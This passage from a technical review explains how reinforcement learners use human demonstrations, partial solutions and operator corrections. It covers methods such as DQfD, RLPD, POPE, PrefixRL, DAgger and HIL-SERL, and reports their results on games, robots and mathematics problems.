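where $a_E$ is the person's action and $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the person's action has an estimated value of 2.0 and the best alternative 1.5, the loss is $1.5 + 0.8 - 2.0 = 0.3$. It reaches zero once the person's action leads by at least 0.8. The program applies this loss only to the demonstrations, so in its own experience it can come to prefer something else.

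DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than the same kind of learner without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and the learner without demonstrations took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the person's best attempt in 14 games, while cloning alone scored below the person in every game. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQfD averaged 4,740 points, a record at the time for this type of learner, though Go-Explore later scored far more without human examples.

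DQfD never deletes the demonstrations, although it overwrites its own old experience. Hester and colleagues found that keeping them matters, since a rival method that only filled the memory with demonstrations at the start did worse. In the hardest games, DQfD used the demonstrations more often as training went on, because they became more useful as it reached new screens.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, tried a similar approach on eight tasks in a three-dimensional world whose layout, colours and shapes changed with every attempt. In one task, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and go through to collect an apple, which is usually the only reward. Three people recorded a total of 100 demonstrations for each task, and the average length ranged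 from 280 to 853 frames across tasks.

The R2D3 agent learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average demonstrator on four. Without demonstrations, the same agent never earned a reward on any of them, and on several tasks no rival method succeeded even once in tens of billions of steps. Behavioural cloning and a version of DQfD used the same demonstrations but did not learn any of the tasks. These methods were among the strongest of 2019, so the results show how hard such tasks were then but are weak evidence about current methods.

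The demonstrations helped R2D3 long before its first success. In a task that required pushing a coloured block onto a sensor, it began to learn from reward only after about 20 billion steps. By 5 billion steps, it was already spending its time in the relevant part of the room and moving the blocks, while the agent without demonstrations wandered at random. R2D3 also found a method that the demonstrators had not used. In another task, they all stacked two objects to keep a sensor pressed, but R2D3 found a bug that kept the sensor active without stacking.

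The best share of demonstrations in each training batch was so small that a batch could contain none. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that with a larger share, the agent could fit the demonstrations too closely, a particular danger when the layout keeps changing.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used a much larger share of earlier data. Their method, RLPD, draws half of every batch from earlier data and half from new experience. It has no cloning phase and no loss that favours the person's actions. To stop bad value estimates for untried actions from spreading, it rescales the signals inside the value network, which limits every estimate to the size of the final layer's weights, $|Q(s,a)| \le \|w\|$. The learner can still try actions that the person never took, but it cannot assign them absurdly high values.

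The researchers tested RLPD on three simulated tasks for a robot hand: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. With only 22 human demonstrations, it beat earlier methods that used a much larger set of recordings. Without the rescaling, it made no progress on any of the three tasks. Performance did not depend much on the share of earlier data, and a share of one half was the best compromise overall.

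RLPD became a standard choice for real robots. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, uses it as its core algorithm, and the plug-inserting system of Luo and colleagues uses the same half-and-half rule. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that random sampling in a fixed proportion repeats redundant data and misses important data, because it does not account for which steps are useful to the current policy.

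### Copies that are too narrow

When training starts with cloning, the cloned policy also determines which actions the learner tries next. A cloned policy that performs well can still be a poor starting point if it rules out actions that later learning needs.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, define coverage for this purpose. A policy $\pi$ covers the demonstrator's policy $\pi^\beta$ with parameter $\gamma$ if

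$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi^\beta(a \mid s)$$

for every state, action and step. With $\gamma = 0.01$, an action that the demonstrator takes one time in ten might appear only once in 1,000 tries.

Cloning from few examples can reduce $\gamma$ to zero. Suppose a person nudges the plug sideways on one in ten visits to some state. There is a 59 per cent chance that five recorded visits include no nudge. A policy that copies the observed frequencies then gives the nudge zero probability, and reinforcement learning that relies on the policy's own attempts will never test whether it works. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, on some tasks and with too few demonstrations, this happens at least half the time and the learner never matches the demonstrator's performance. A neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has much the same effect.

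Adding a little randomness everywhere is an expensive remedy. If 1 per cent of actions are random, 63 per cent of 100-step attempts contain at least one, including at delicate moments where the recordings leave no doubt about what to do. The researchers' alternative is to add variety only where the data are thin. In the simplest case, they replace the observed frequency of an action with

$$\frac{\text{times the person took it} + 1}{\text{visits to the state} + \text{number of possible actions}}.$$

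If there are two possible actions in a state and the person took the same one on all five visits, the other gets a probability of 1 in 7. After 500 such visits, it gets 1 in 502. The final policy mixes these probabilities with those of the ordinary copy. Robots' states almost never repeat exactly, so for robots the researchers train many predictors on different samples of the demonstrations and add noise to the copied actions wherever the predictors disagree.

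On 16 simulated tasks, the copy made by ordinary cloning at first succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts and the broader copy in 24 per cent. Each then practised 2,000 times, and the results trained an estimate of $Q$. When the robot drew several actions from its policy at each step and carried out the one with the highest estimate, the ordinary copy succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts and the broader one in 63 per cent. Uniform noise gave 48 per cent. The broader copy also improved more in a small test on a real arm, with ten demonstrations and 100 practice attempts. At putting toy corn in a pot, it went from 7 to 13 successes out of 20, while the ordinary copy went from 3 to 5.

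A cloned policy's success before practice therefore poorly predicts how much it can improve. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite similar findings for language models, which can perform worse after further training when they start with a lower prediction loss, because they have become overconfident.

The broader copy's advantage came mainly from the actions it proposed, not from the experience it collected. In a simulated lifting task, the researchers let one policy practise and another propose the actions in the final test. The broader copy succeeded in 83 per cent of tests when it used estimates learned from the ordinary copy's practice, about the same as with estimates from its own. The ordinary copy succeeded in 68 per cent with estimates from its own practice and 29 per cent with estimates from the broader copy's.

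## Human work as a starting point for the learner's own search

Unlike cloning, which copies the actions in a demonstration, a guided start uses only the situations. The learner begins partway through a known good solution and finds the remaining actions itself. For example, a policy that starts practice with the plug already resting against the socket learns to push from its own successes and failures, so it doesn't have to pick up the person's pauses. A guided start can also use a recording that shows only positions, without the commands that produced them.

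### Opening the lock backwards

Opening a lock with 20 two-way choices takes 1,048,576 random attempts on average. Suppose that somebody has opened it once, and that the learner can start from any point that person passed through. The learner first starts with 19 choices already made and finds the last one in two tries on average. It then starts with 18 made and, because it already knows the last choice, only has to find the 19th, which again takes two tries on average. Working back through all 20 choices this way takes 40 tries on average.

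The attempts get longer as the start moves back, so the number of individual choices is $2 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 420$, or $H(H+1)$ in general. Random search makes about 21 million choices. Small steps are important here, since moving the start back five choices at a time would take $4 \times 2^5 = 128$ tries, and moving it back all 20 at once is random search.

The calculation assumes that the learner retains a choice after one success. A neural network usually needs several successes, which multiplies the total but doesn't change how it grows.

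The more important assumptions are that the learner can start in any state along the solution and that the solution is good. If the tenth recorded choice is wrong, practice from any later state never produces a reward. A clumsy solution that works does less harm, because the learner can improve on the ending and eventually practises the whole task. The learner may still miss a better route that leaves the person's path early.

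### A single game of *Montezuma's Revenge*

Salimans and Chen applied this idea in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. Their agent started each game from a state in one recording of human play and used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise the game score. It received no reward for imitating the human player. In a toy environment, they showed that running time grows exponentially with the number of states between rewards for ordinary methods, but only quadratically for theirs, as with the lock.

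The trained agent reached 74,500 points in 2018, a record at the time and far above DQfD's average.

Like Go-Explore, this method relies on restoring a saved game exactly, which Irpan (2018) criticised in Go-Explore. Go-Explore's second phase applied the same backward method to its own best runs rather than a human's.

### Searching near the expert's path

In the lock and the video game, the learner can tell when it has succeeded. Swamy studies a harder case, in which the learner has demonstrations but no reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning handles this case by repeatedly picking a reward function that scores the expert above the learner, then training the learner on it. Once no permitted reward function scores the expert above the learner, the learner must also match the expert on the true reward function, provided that it is among those permitted.

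Each round may require solving a complete exploration problem. Swamy proves that in the worst case, getting within half of the best possible return takes on the order of $|A|^H$ steps of interaction, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

Swamy's remedy is to start practice at states drawn from the demonstrations. The learner takes one random action there and follows its current policy to the end, which gives an estimate of how good that action was. It then favours the better actions at those states. The interaction needed for one round of this local search grows as

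$$\frac{H^3 |A|^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

multiplied by a logarithmic factor for the number of policies and reward functions, where $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. For 40 two-way choices, $|A|^H$ is 1.1 trillion and $H^3|A|^2$ is 256,000. Even with $\epsilon = 0.1$, which multiplies the second figure by 100, the saving is enormous.

The learner only has to do as well as the expert, so searching near the demonstrations is enough. A policy far from the demonstrations may score much higher on a reward function designed to expose the learner's faults, but finding that policy would be wasted effort.

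With this saving, however, the final policy can fall short of the expert by as much as $\epsilon H^2$, whereas for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the shortfall grows only in proportion to $H$. The shortfall can be larger because an early mistake can take the policy to states where it never started practice.

Cloning has the same worst case, but Swamy gives an example in which guided starts do better. A learner walks along a path three rows wide and earns a point for each step it spends in the top two rows. The expert always walks in the middle row. The learner's policy has a 10 per cent chance of slipping down a row at the second step and otherwise goes straight. If the learner clones the expert's first step, it stays in the middle, so a slip takes it to the bottom row and it loses the remaining 99 points of a 100-step walk, an average loss of 9.9. If it instead tries out first steps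 and follows each attempt to the end, it finds that moving up is safer, because a slip then takes it only to the middle row and it loses nothing. Moving up allows for the learner's chance of slipping, which the expert had no reason to consider.

In practice, one can mix the two kinds of start. Swamy found that starting half of the attempts at demonstrated states worked best for simulated walking robots, while starting all of them there worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder. The mixed method learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning in four of five environments. There is little theory about how to choose the mixture.

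### When nobody can restore the state

A robot arm can go back along a recorded path, but nobody can place a humanoid robot halfway through a back-flip.

Swamy offers two substitutes. One is to train on a mixture of the expert's data and the learner's own, much as RLPD does, so the learner trains on good states without being placed in them. The other is to learn a model of the environment, a program that predicts what each action will do, and to practise from demonstrated states inside that model. The robot then needs the real world only to collect data for the model and to check the policy. The guarantee is weaker because errors in the model add to the loss, again multiplied by $H^2$.

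Swamy tested both on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through a large maze without a reward signal. Earlier interactive methods scored zero. Mixed data alone scored above zero but below cloning. Adding either real resets or resets inside the learned model raised the score above cloning. Resets inside the model needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as real resets to match cloning. As with the lock, the starting points inside the model moved from the end of the demonstrations towards the beginning.

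The learned model needs enough data. On simulated walking tasks, the version that used the model performed worse when Swamy supplied only five demonstrations.

### The first part of a written solution

With a language model, restoring a state only means pasting in text, such as the first half of a proof.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, did this with human-written solutions to mathematics problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They allowed up to 32,000 tokens per attempt because a shorter limit cuts off some correct answers and makes problems look harder than they are.

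These problems were hard for the model, but not all were impossible. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, it still has a 28 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. In a separate evaluation, the untrained model solved 0.6 per cent of the problems on a single attempt and 7.4 per cent within 16 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore had a few successes to learn from.

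Qu and colleagues first tried to manage without the human solutions:

- They added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy grew out of control and the model solved no more problems than with ordinary training.
- They let a single update change token probabilities further, so that a rare success would have more effect. This also increased entropy without solving more problems.
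- They rewarded pass@$k$ instead of single-attempt success. This made results worse, and larger values of $k$ did more damage. If a model never succeeds, its pass@$k$ is zero too. If it succeeds rarely, the new objective gives some of the credit to failed attempts, which weakens the signal from the success.
- They mixed in 256 problems that the model solved about 30 per cent of the time. Progress on the hard problems was quicker at first but levelled off below what training on hard problems alone achieved. Problems that it solved 60 per cent of the time were even less helpful.

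Qu and colleagues attribute the last result to ray interference, in which problems that already earn reward dominate the updates to the weights that all the problems share. They illustrated it with just two problems, one easy and one hard. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one, and a closely related easy problem sped it up only slightly.

Their own method gave the model the opening of the human solution. For each problem, they tried openings of several evenly spaced lengths and kept the shortest that let the untrained model succeed at least once. If none did, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They instructed the model to study the partial solution and continue it. Half of the training set was problems with an opening, and the other half was the same problems without one. Training rewarded the model only for what it wrote after the opening.

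The results below are percentages, all for problems given without an opening. HMMT is a mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with openings | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
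| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on openings plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| Openings, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

The openings raised pass@1 on the hard problems by only 1.9 percentage points but pass@16 by 9.6, equivalent to about 25 more of the 256 problems. They mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts, and it still failed most of these problems on a typical attempt. Since the model had trained on the hard problems, the HMMT scores are better evidence of general improvement.

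The benefit was largest in the mixed training sets that developers normally use. With 1,000 easy problems added, ordinary training reached only 2.2 per cent on the hard ones, while training with openings still reached 14.0 per cent. On AIME 2025, an easier competition, the openings made no difference in this setting (62.0 per cent against 61.9).

Fine-tuning on the full solutions raised the score on the hard problems slightly, from 0.6 to 2.0 per cent, but lowered the AIME score from 48 to 34. Human solutions are written in a different style from the model's own long reasoning. Qu and colleagues found that long fine-tuning made the model memorise them and lose variety, and that stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either style. Fine-tuning alone predictably did worse than reinforcement learning, which let the model practise. More tellingly, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning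 solved hardly any more hard problems than reinforcement learning without it, so the solutions were more useful as starting points for the model's own search than as text to copy.

### Why practice with help carries over

It isn't obvious why practice at finishing solutions should help the model when it is no longer given the opening, since it never learned to begin a solution itself.

Qu and colleagues explain it by stitching. Practice with openings teaches the model to succeed from certain intermediate situations, so an unaided attempt only has to reach one of them. With the lock, two situations are the same only if every choice so far was the same. For a language model, they argue, similar internal states are enough, and many different texts can produce them. Reasoning models also tend to restate the problem, recheck earlier steps and start again. When they do this after a human opening,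 they pass through situations close to the start of the problem, which they could have reached unaided.

To test whether going back over earlier steps connects the two kinds of attempt, the researchers changed the instruction, telling the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of the opening. If it does, this change should weaken the transfer. The model did better than before when it had the opening and worse when it didn't. In an example problem, its unaided solution also resembled the human one less. This is good evidence that revisiting matters, although the experiment did not directly measure whether the internal states overlap.

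Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, argue that joining a learned ending to a new beginning can't be the full explanation. Their method, PrefixRL, also starts the learner from partial solutions. They found that training only on problems with these openings improved performance on the same problems without them. When all the openings were very long, the improvement was slower but still appeared after about 800 training steps.

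They then tracked the model's strategies on two problems by searching its answers for keywords. On one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90 per cent of the model's answers used it at first. That share fell steadily during training, while a strategy based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2 per cent of answers, became more common. The same shift happened in unaided attempts. This shift away from the approach in the openings would be hard to explain if the model were only learning to reproduce an opening and attach an ending.

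The opening can also come from a different problem. Setlur and colleagues gave the model one hard problem with a full solution and asked it to solve a related one. After training, it solved the related problem in 63 per cent of sets of four attempts. It solved the example problem in 60 per cent, although it had received no reward on that problem. Training directly on the related problem alone reached 18 per cent. Unrelated problems gave no such benefit. Shared internal representations would explain this result, and they are also part of the stitching account, so the two explanations are closer than the dispute suggests.

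### Dependence on the opening

A model may also learn to rely on the help. In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang and colleagues object that giving a model the opening of a solution puts it in situations it may never reach by itself, so it can struggle once the opening is removed. In their joint method, a second model sees the expert solution and narrows the choice of tokens, but the model being trained never sees that solution. If the resulting answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight failed attempts.

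On six tests, a 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 32.0 per cent after this training and 27.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning. It averaged 25.5 after Prefix-RFT, a method that uses openings from expert solutions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 35.4, 31.8 and 31.5, in the same order.

These tests are weaker evidence against POPE than they appear. According to Setlur and colleagues, Prefix-RFT also trains the model to imitate expert text, which POPE and PrefixRL avoid. POPE depends on a model that follows instructions well, and these tests used models without instruction training. Wang and colleagues used an instruction-trained model on two sets of interactive tasks, where Prefix-RFT averaged 69.1 per cent, ordinary reinforcement learning 67.5 and the joint method 74.3.

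Another way to prevent dependence is to withdraw the help gradually. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) uses the length of the opening to control difficulty. During training, a program lengthens or shortens the openings to keep the success rate $p$ near 50 per cent, then reduces them to nothing over roughly the last fifth of the run. A rate of 50 per cent maximises the variance of the reward within a group, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.05 at $p = 0.05$. Opening the lock backwards also meets this target, since every stage begins with an even chance of success.

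With the same training compute, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with this method solved 2.1 times as many unseen problems as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.6. The comparison excludes the compute used to measure the problems' difficulty beforehand. Some of the gain may come from continually adjusting the help, because a fixed opening becomes too easy as the model improves.

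*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the learner the first part of a solution only after every unaided attempt at a problem has failed. The method keeps an aided answer only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones.

### Openings written by models

In most of these methods, the solution doesn't have to come from a person. Beliaev used solutions that another language model had generated and that came with the training data. *Beacon* (2026) trains models to reason about images with the help of tools. When every attempt at a problem has failed, a stronger model must first solve it correctly, then write hints that leave out the answer.

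PrefixRL can work without a stronger model. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems on which an 8-billion-parameter model had failed 512 times, and kept sampling until it had solved each of them once. They took three openings from each successful answer, each ending at a random point between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through, and trained on these together with the original problems. The best alternative was to fine-tune on the successful answers and then apply reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half as much compute, including the compute used to find the first successes, and scored 12 percentage points higher on AIME 2025. Openings from a different model family worked about as well.

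PrefixRL relies on information from the initial search, which can take many attempts. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts needs about 5,000 to produce its first solution. Ordinary training would make little use of such a rare success, whereas PrefixRL saves it and starts from it repeatedly. Setlur and colleagues prove that in the worst case the difference is exponential in the length of the answer because, as with the lock, the learner masters the ending first and then works backwards.

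The method therefore only covers problems that some available model can solve with a practical amount of sampling. If the chance of success is one in a trillion, sampling a first solution is impractical, and a human one is very valuable. Its value falls as models improve, and once any model can solve the problem occasionally, a human solution saves only the compute needed to sample one. Human solutions can also be cheap. POPE needed only the openings of existing ones, whereas having people write out long reasoning in the style of a model would be prohibitively expensive.

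People also contribute the problems and a way to check the answers. All these language-model methods require a check on whether an attempt succeeded, so none would work on a question whose answer nobody can verify. Setting up that check in advance doesn't count as human-in-the-loop training, so PrefixRL with a model's own solutions involves no person during reinforcement learning. The model's first rare successes still come partly from pre-training on human text.

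Even a human opening may not be enough for some problems. Qu and colleagues point out that a model may lack the knowledge a solution depends on, and then it can't use the opening however clearly the instruction is written. They suggest that such a model may have to train on the human solution, but leave open how to do that without the memorisation and loss of variety that fine-tuning caused in their experiments.

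## Corrections while the learner practises

Demonstrations and guided starts cover only situations a known solution passes through. A correction, where a person takes over or replaces an action during practice, adds a human decision in a situation the learner itself got into. If a policy often tilts a plug, the operator will often straighten it, so the training data will contain many examples of straightening.

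### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

The classic method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. A person records demonstrations, and the computer clones a first policy from them.
2. The current policy attempts the task while the computer records the states it reaches.
3. The person labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
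4. The computer adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

Suppose again that each step done correctly earns one point. A cloned policy's loss can grow with $H^2$ because it may never recover from its first mistake, even if a person could have recovered in one step.

DAgger lowers the error rate $\epsilon$ in the states that the learner itself visits. To see why this helps, imagine that the learner makes the first $t$ decisions of an attempt and the person makes the rest. Raising $t$ from 0 to $H$ turns the person's attempt into the learner's, one decision at a time. Each change matters only if the learner errs at that step, and the cost is then what the person would lose in recovering from that one error. If this cost is never more than $u$ points, then

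$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le u\,\epsilon H.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $H = 100$ and $u = 3$, DAgger loses at most 0.3 points, while cloning can lose 10. If a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again $\epsilon H^2$. DAgger therefore has an advantage when a mistake jams a plug that an operator could free, but not when it cracks the socket. Foster, Block and Misra's negative result for DAgger remains valid because it assumes nothing about recovery. The learner must also be able to reach the same low error rate on a wider range of states.

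### Who decides when to take over

DAgger needs a person who is always available and can name the right action without holding the controls. For a robot arm, the person must specify a precise movement without feeling or seeing its effect.

HG-DAgger (2019), short for "human-gated DAgger", lets a person decide when to intervene. The person watches the robot, takes the controls when it is doing badly, and hands them back once it is out of trouble. This is a more natural way to give corrections, but somebody has to watch all the time. ThriftyDAgger (2021) has the robot ask for help when a state is unfamiliar or when it estimates a high risk of failure. The person can do something else between requests, but the robot may ask too late if its risk estimate is poor.

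### Emergency stops

The simplest intervention is a stop button, which ends the attempt without showing the learner what it should have done. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studies stops as a way to speed up learning. In its method, an attempt ends with no further reward as soon as the learner leaves a permitted set of states. A supervisor can define this set by pressing the button, or a program can derive it from recordings of the states an expert visits. The recordings don't need to include the expert's actions, so ordinary video may be enough.

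When a person stops the learner from entering certain states, it has less to explore because it no longer has to find out what happens there. Theoretical bounds on learning time often include a term with the square of the number of states, so barring half the states can cut that term to a quarter.

To measure the price, let $h(s)$ be the chance that the expert visits state $s$ at least once during an attempt, and suppose that each step earns at most one point. The best policy within the permitted set then falls short of the expert by at most

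$$H \sum_{s\ \text{barred}} h(s).$$

If $H = 100$ and the chances for all the barred states add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points. If the expert never enters the barred states, the learner can still match the expert. This loss is measured against the expert, not the best possible policy. If the best solution is a shortcut through a barred region, the learner can't find it by practising within the permitted set. The loss lasts as long as the stops do, and Ainsworth and colleagues suggest using restricted training as a warm start, then continuing without the restriction.

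They tested stops on small simulated tasks. On a slippery grid, they barred the half of the squares that an optimal policy visited least. Standard algorithms then learned much faster and finished only slightly worse. With a simulated running animal, stops also improved the final result. Without stops, many learners flipped onto their backs and scooted along instead of running. In all these tests, the expert was a policy that a computer had already found, so the results show how much a good boundary can help, but not whether people stop the learner at the right moments.

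A stop also does not correct a learner that never moves, because the starting state is always permitted, since the expert begins every attempt there. This problem would be solved if each state were permitted only at the times when the expert visits it, but the computer would then have to store a separate set of permitted states for every step.

### HIL-SERL: takeovers as experience for reinforcement learning

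DAgger and its variants train a policy to reproduce what the person did. HIL-SERL, the robot system that Luo and colleagues built, instead uses takeovers as experience for reinforcement learning.

Preparation is short. An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. These examples train the classifier that provides the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise while the operator watches with one hand on a 3D mouse.

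The system stores the operator's steps during a takeover in both the demonstration buffer and the practice buffer, but stores the robot's own steps only in the practice buffer. Each training batch draws equally on the two buffers, so takeover steps are sampled more often. If the demonstration buffer held 4,000 steps and the practice buffer 40,000, a takeover step would be sampled 11 times as often as one of the robot's own.

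The learning algorithm is based on RLPD, an off-policy method. Like RLPD, it has no term that rewards copying the operator, so a human action influences the learned policy only if its estimated value is relatively high.

How the operator takes over also matters. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, especially early in training, because this makes the value estimates too high. This is probably because, if the operator rescues the robot from every jam, jams are followed by success in the training data, and the robot learns to value them too highly.

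The table gives results for seven of the tasks. Times in seconds are for completing the task once.

| Task | Practice, hours | Imitation, success | HIL-SERL, success | Imitation, seconds | HIL-SERL, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
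| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Across all twelve tasks, imitation succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials and HIL-SERL in all of them. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a method with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

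For most tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, which had as many practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of takeovers. The gap on those tasks therefore comes mainly from how each method used the human input. Imitation copies a person's slowness and inconsistency. HIL-SERL multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so a faster success is worth more. It also practises alone between takeovers, which teaches it to recover. When someone forced the gripper open during a task, its trained policies picked the object up again and carried on. The share of steps under human control fell to zero during HIL-SERL's training but did not fall consistently during HG-DAgger's.

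Corrections mattered more for some tasks than for others. The researchers repeated three tasks with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. Success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard panel, but stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in the pan. The flip is mostly a single fast movement, which gives an operator little chance to help. For the same reason, the Jenga robot also trained without corrections. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed every trial of the three tasks.

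Other laboratories have had less success with HIL-SERL. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, adapted the public code to their own robot and five new tasks. HIL-SERL succeeded in 0 to 16.7 per cent of trials, and HG-DAgger did better on all five tasks. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that HIL-SERL failed to learn on two simulated tasks with 8,000 and 12,000 steps of practice, while HG-DAgger made some progress. Training runs were generally longer in *UniIntervene++*, and there HIL-SERL had an average success rate of 83.7 per cent. The three teams were all promoting rival methods, so they had less reason to tune HIL-SERL carefully. Still, copying corrections, as HG-DAgger does, may be better when practice time is very short.

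### How good are the corrections?

Copying makes sense only if the operator's actions are good. To test whether they are, Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely to supervise HIL-SERL training of a simulated arm. Each person supervised three tasks, which produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to score the human actions.

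Only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of the human corrections scored higher than the action the robot would have taken. If the human and robot actions had been equally good, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

The researchers also converted the scores into numbers of steps. When the only reward is 1 at the end, an action that leads to success in $n$ steps has a value of $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if the best action had a value of 0.82 and the person's action a value of 0.53, the person's route would take 63 steps instead of 20, or about 3.2 times as long. The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person took over.

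People also usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled, rather than mainly in response to individual bad actions. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. A rule based on stalled progress flagged 61 per cent of the steps at which people were in control. However, people were in control at only 17.5 per cent of the steps it flagged, compared with 8.4 per cent for random guessing, so most of the timing remains unexplained.

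The study may understate the quality of corrections. Participants saw the scene through two rendered camera views and could control only the gripper's position and whether it was open. The scores also come from one trained policy and may be too low for sound alternatives, such as grasping an object from the other side. But a similar problem appears on real hardware.

*ROVE* (2026) describes how operators wearing motion-capture equipment take over a humanoid robot. They must first match the robot's pose, and even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back or take time to adjust before they make progress. The policy trained with HG-DAgger copied this hesitation. On both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, it did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

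HIL-SERL's good results are compatible with these findings. A value-learning method can benefit from a clumsy takeover because the takeover brings the robot into useful states, and the method eventually learns from the reward which actions were worth keeping.

### Learning from flawed corrections

Recent methods try to get more out of takeovers without trusting every action in them.

Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for each step under human control. With an ordinary value estimate this would backfire, because part of the value of each step passes back to the step before it. The mistake that led to the takeover would inherit most of the bonus, and the policy would learn to repeat it. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates, which training moves towards these targets:

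$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. The policy follows $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but only $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonus, carries value from later states back to earlier ones. The bonus also fades without a schedule, because takeovers become rarer as the robot improves. In a test on putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL completed the task in 15 of 30 trials. The best alternative, which also learned from corrections but had no bonus, never completed it. Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during training, and the alternative needed 36. Q-OIL also beat HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger in simulation with real supervisors, but only four people took part.

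*BEE* starts from the observation that a person can be consistent about one part of a movement and careless about another. It works with a vision-language-action model, a large pre-trained policy that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements. This model stays fixed and proposes an action, and a small second policy learns to adjust it. A third network predicts how a person would correct the proposal, giving an average correction and a spread $\sigma_j$ for each dimension $j$ of the action. Training then limits the quantity

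$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the predicted human choice and $D$ the number of dimensions. When people corrected a robot that was plugging in a phone charger, the spread varied about threefold across the arm's seven joints. The same deviation therefore counted about nine times as much for the most consistent joint as for the most variable.

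In the task of hanging up a snack packet, the fixed model never succeeded by itself, while BEE reached a success rate of 85 per cent with people in control for 17 per cent of training steps. A method that used the corrections without this weighting reached 22 per cent and needed people for 62 per cent of steps. Applying one overall limit to all the dimensions worked as well as BEE on the charger but much worse on the snack packet. The approach assumes that consistent corrections are good ones, so a bad habit that an operator repeats every time would produce a small spread and therefore a tight constraint.

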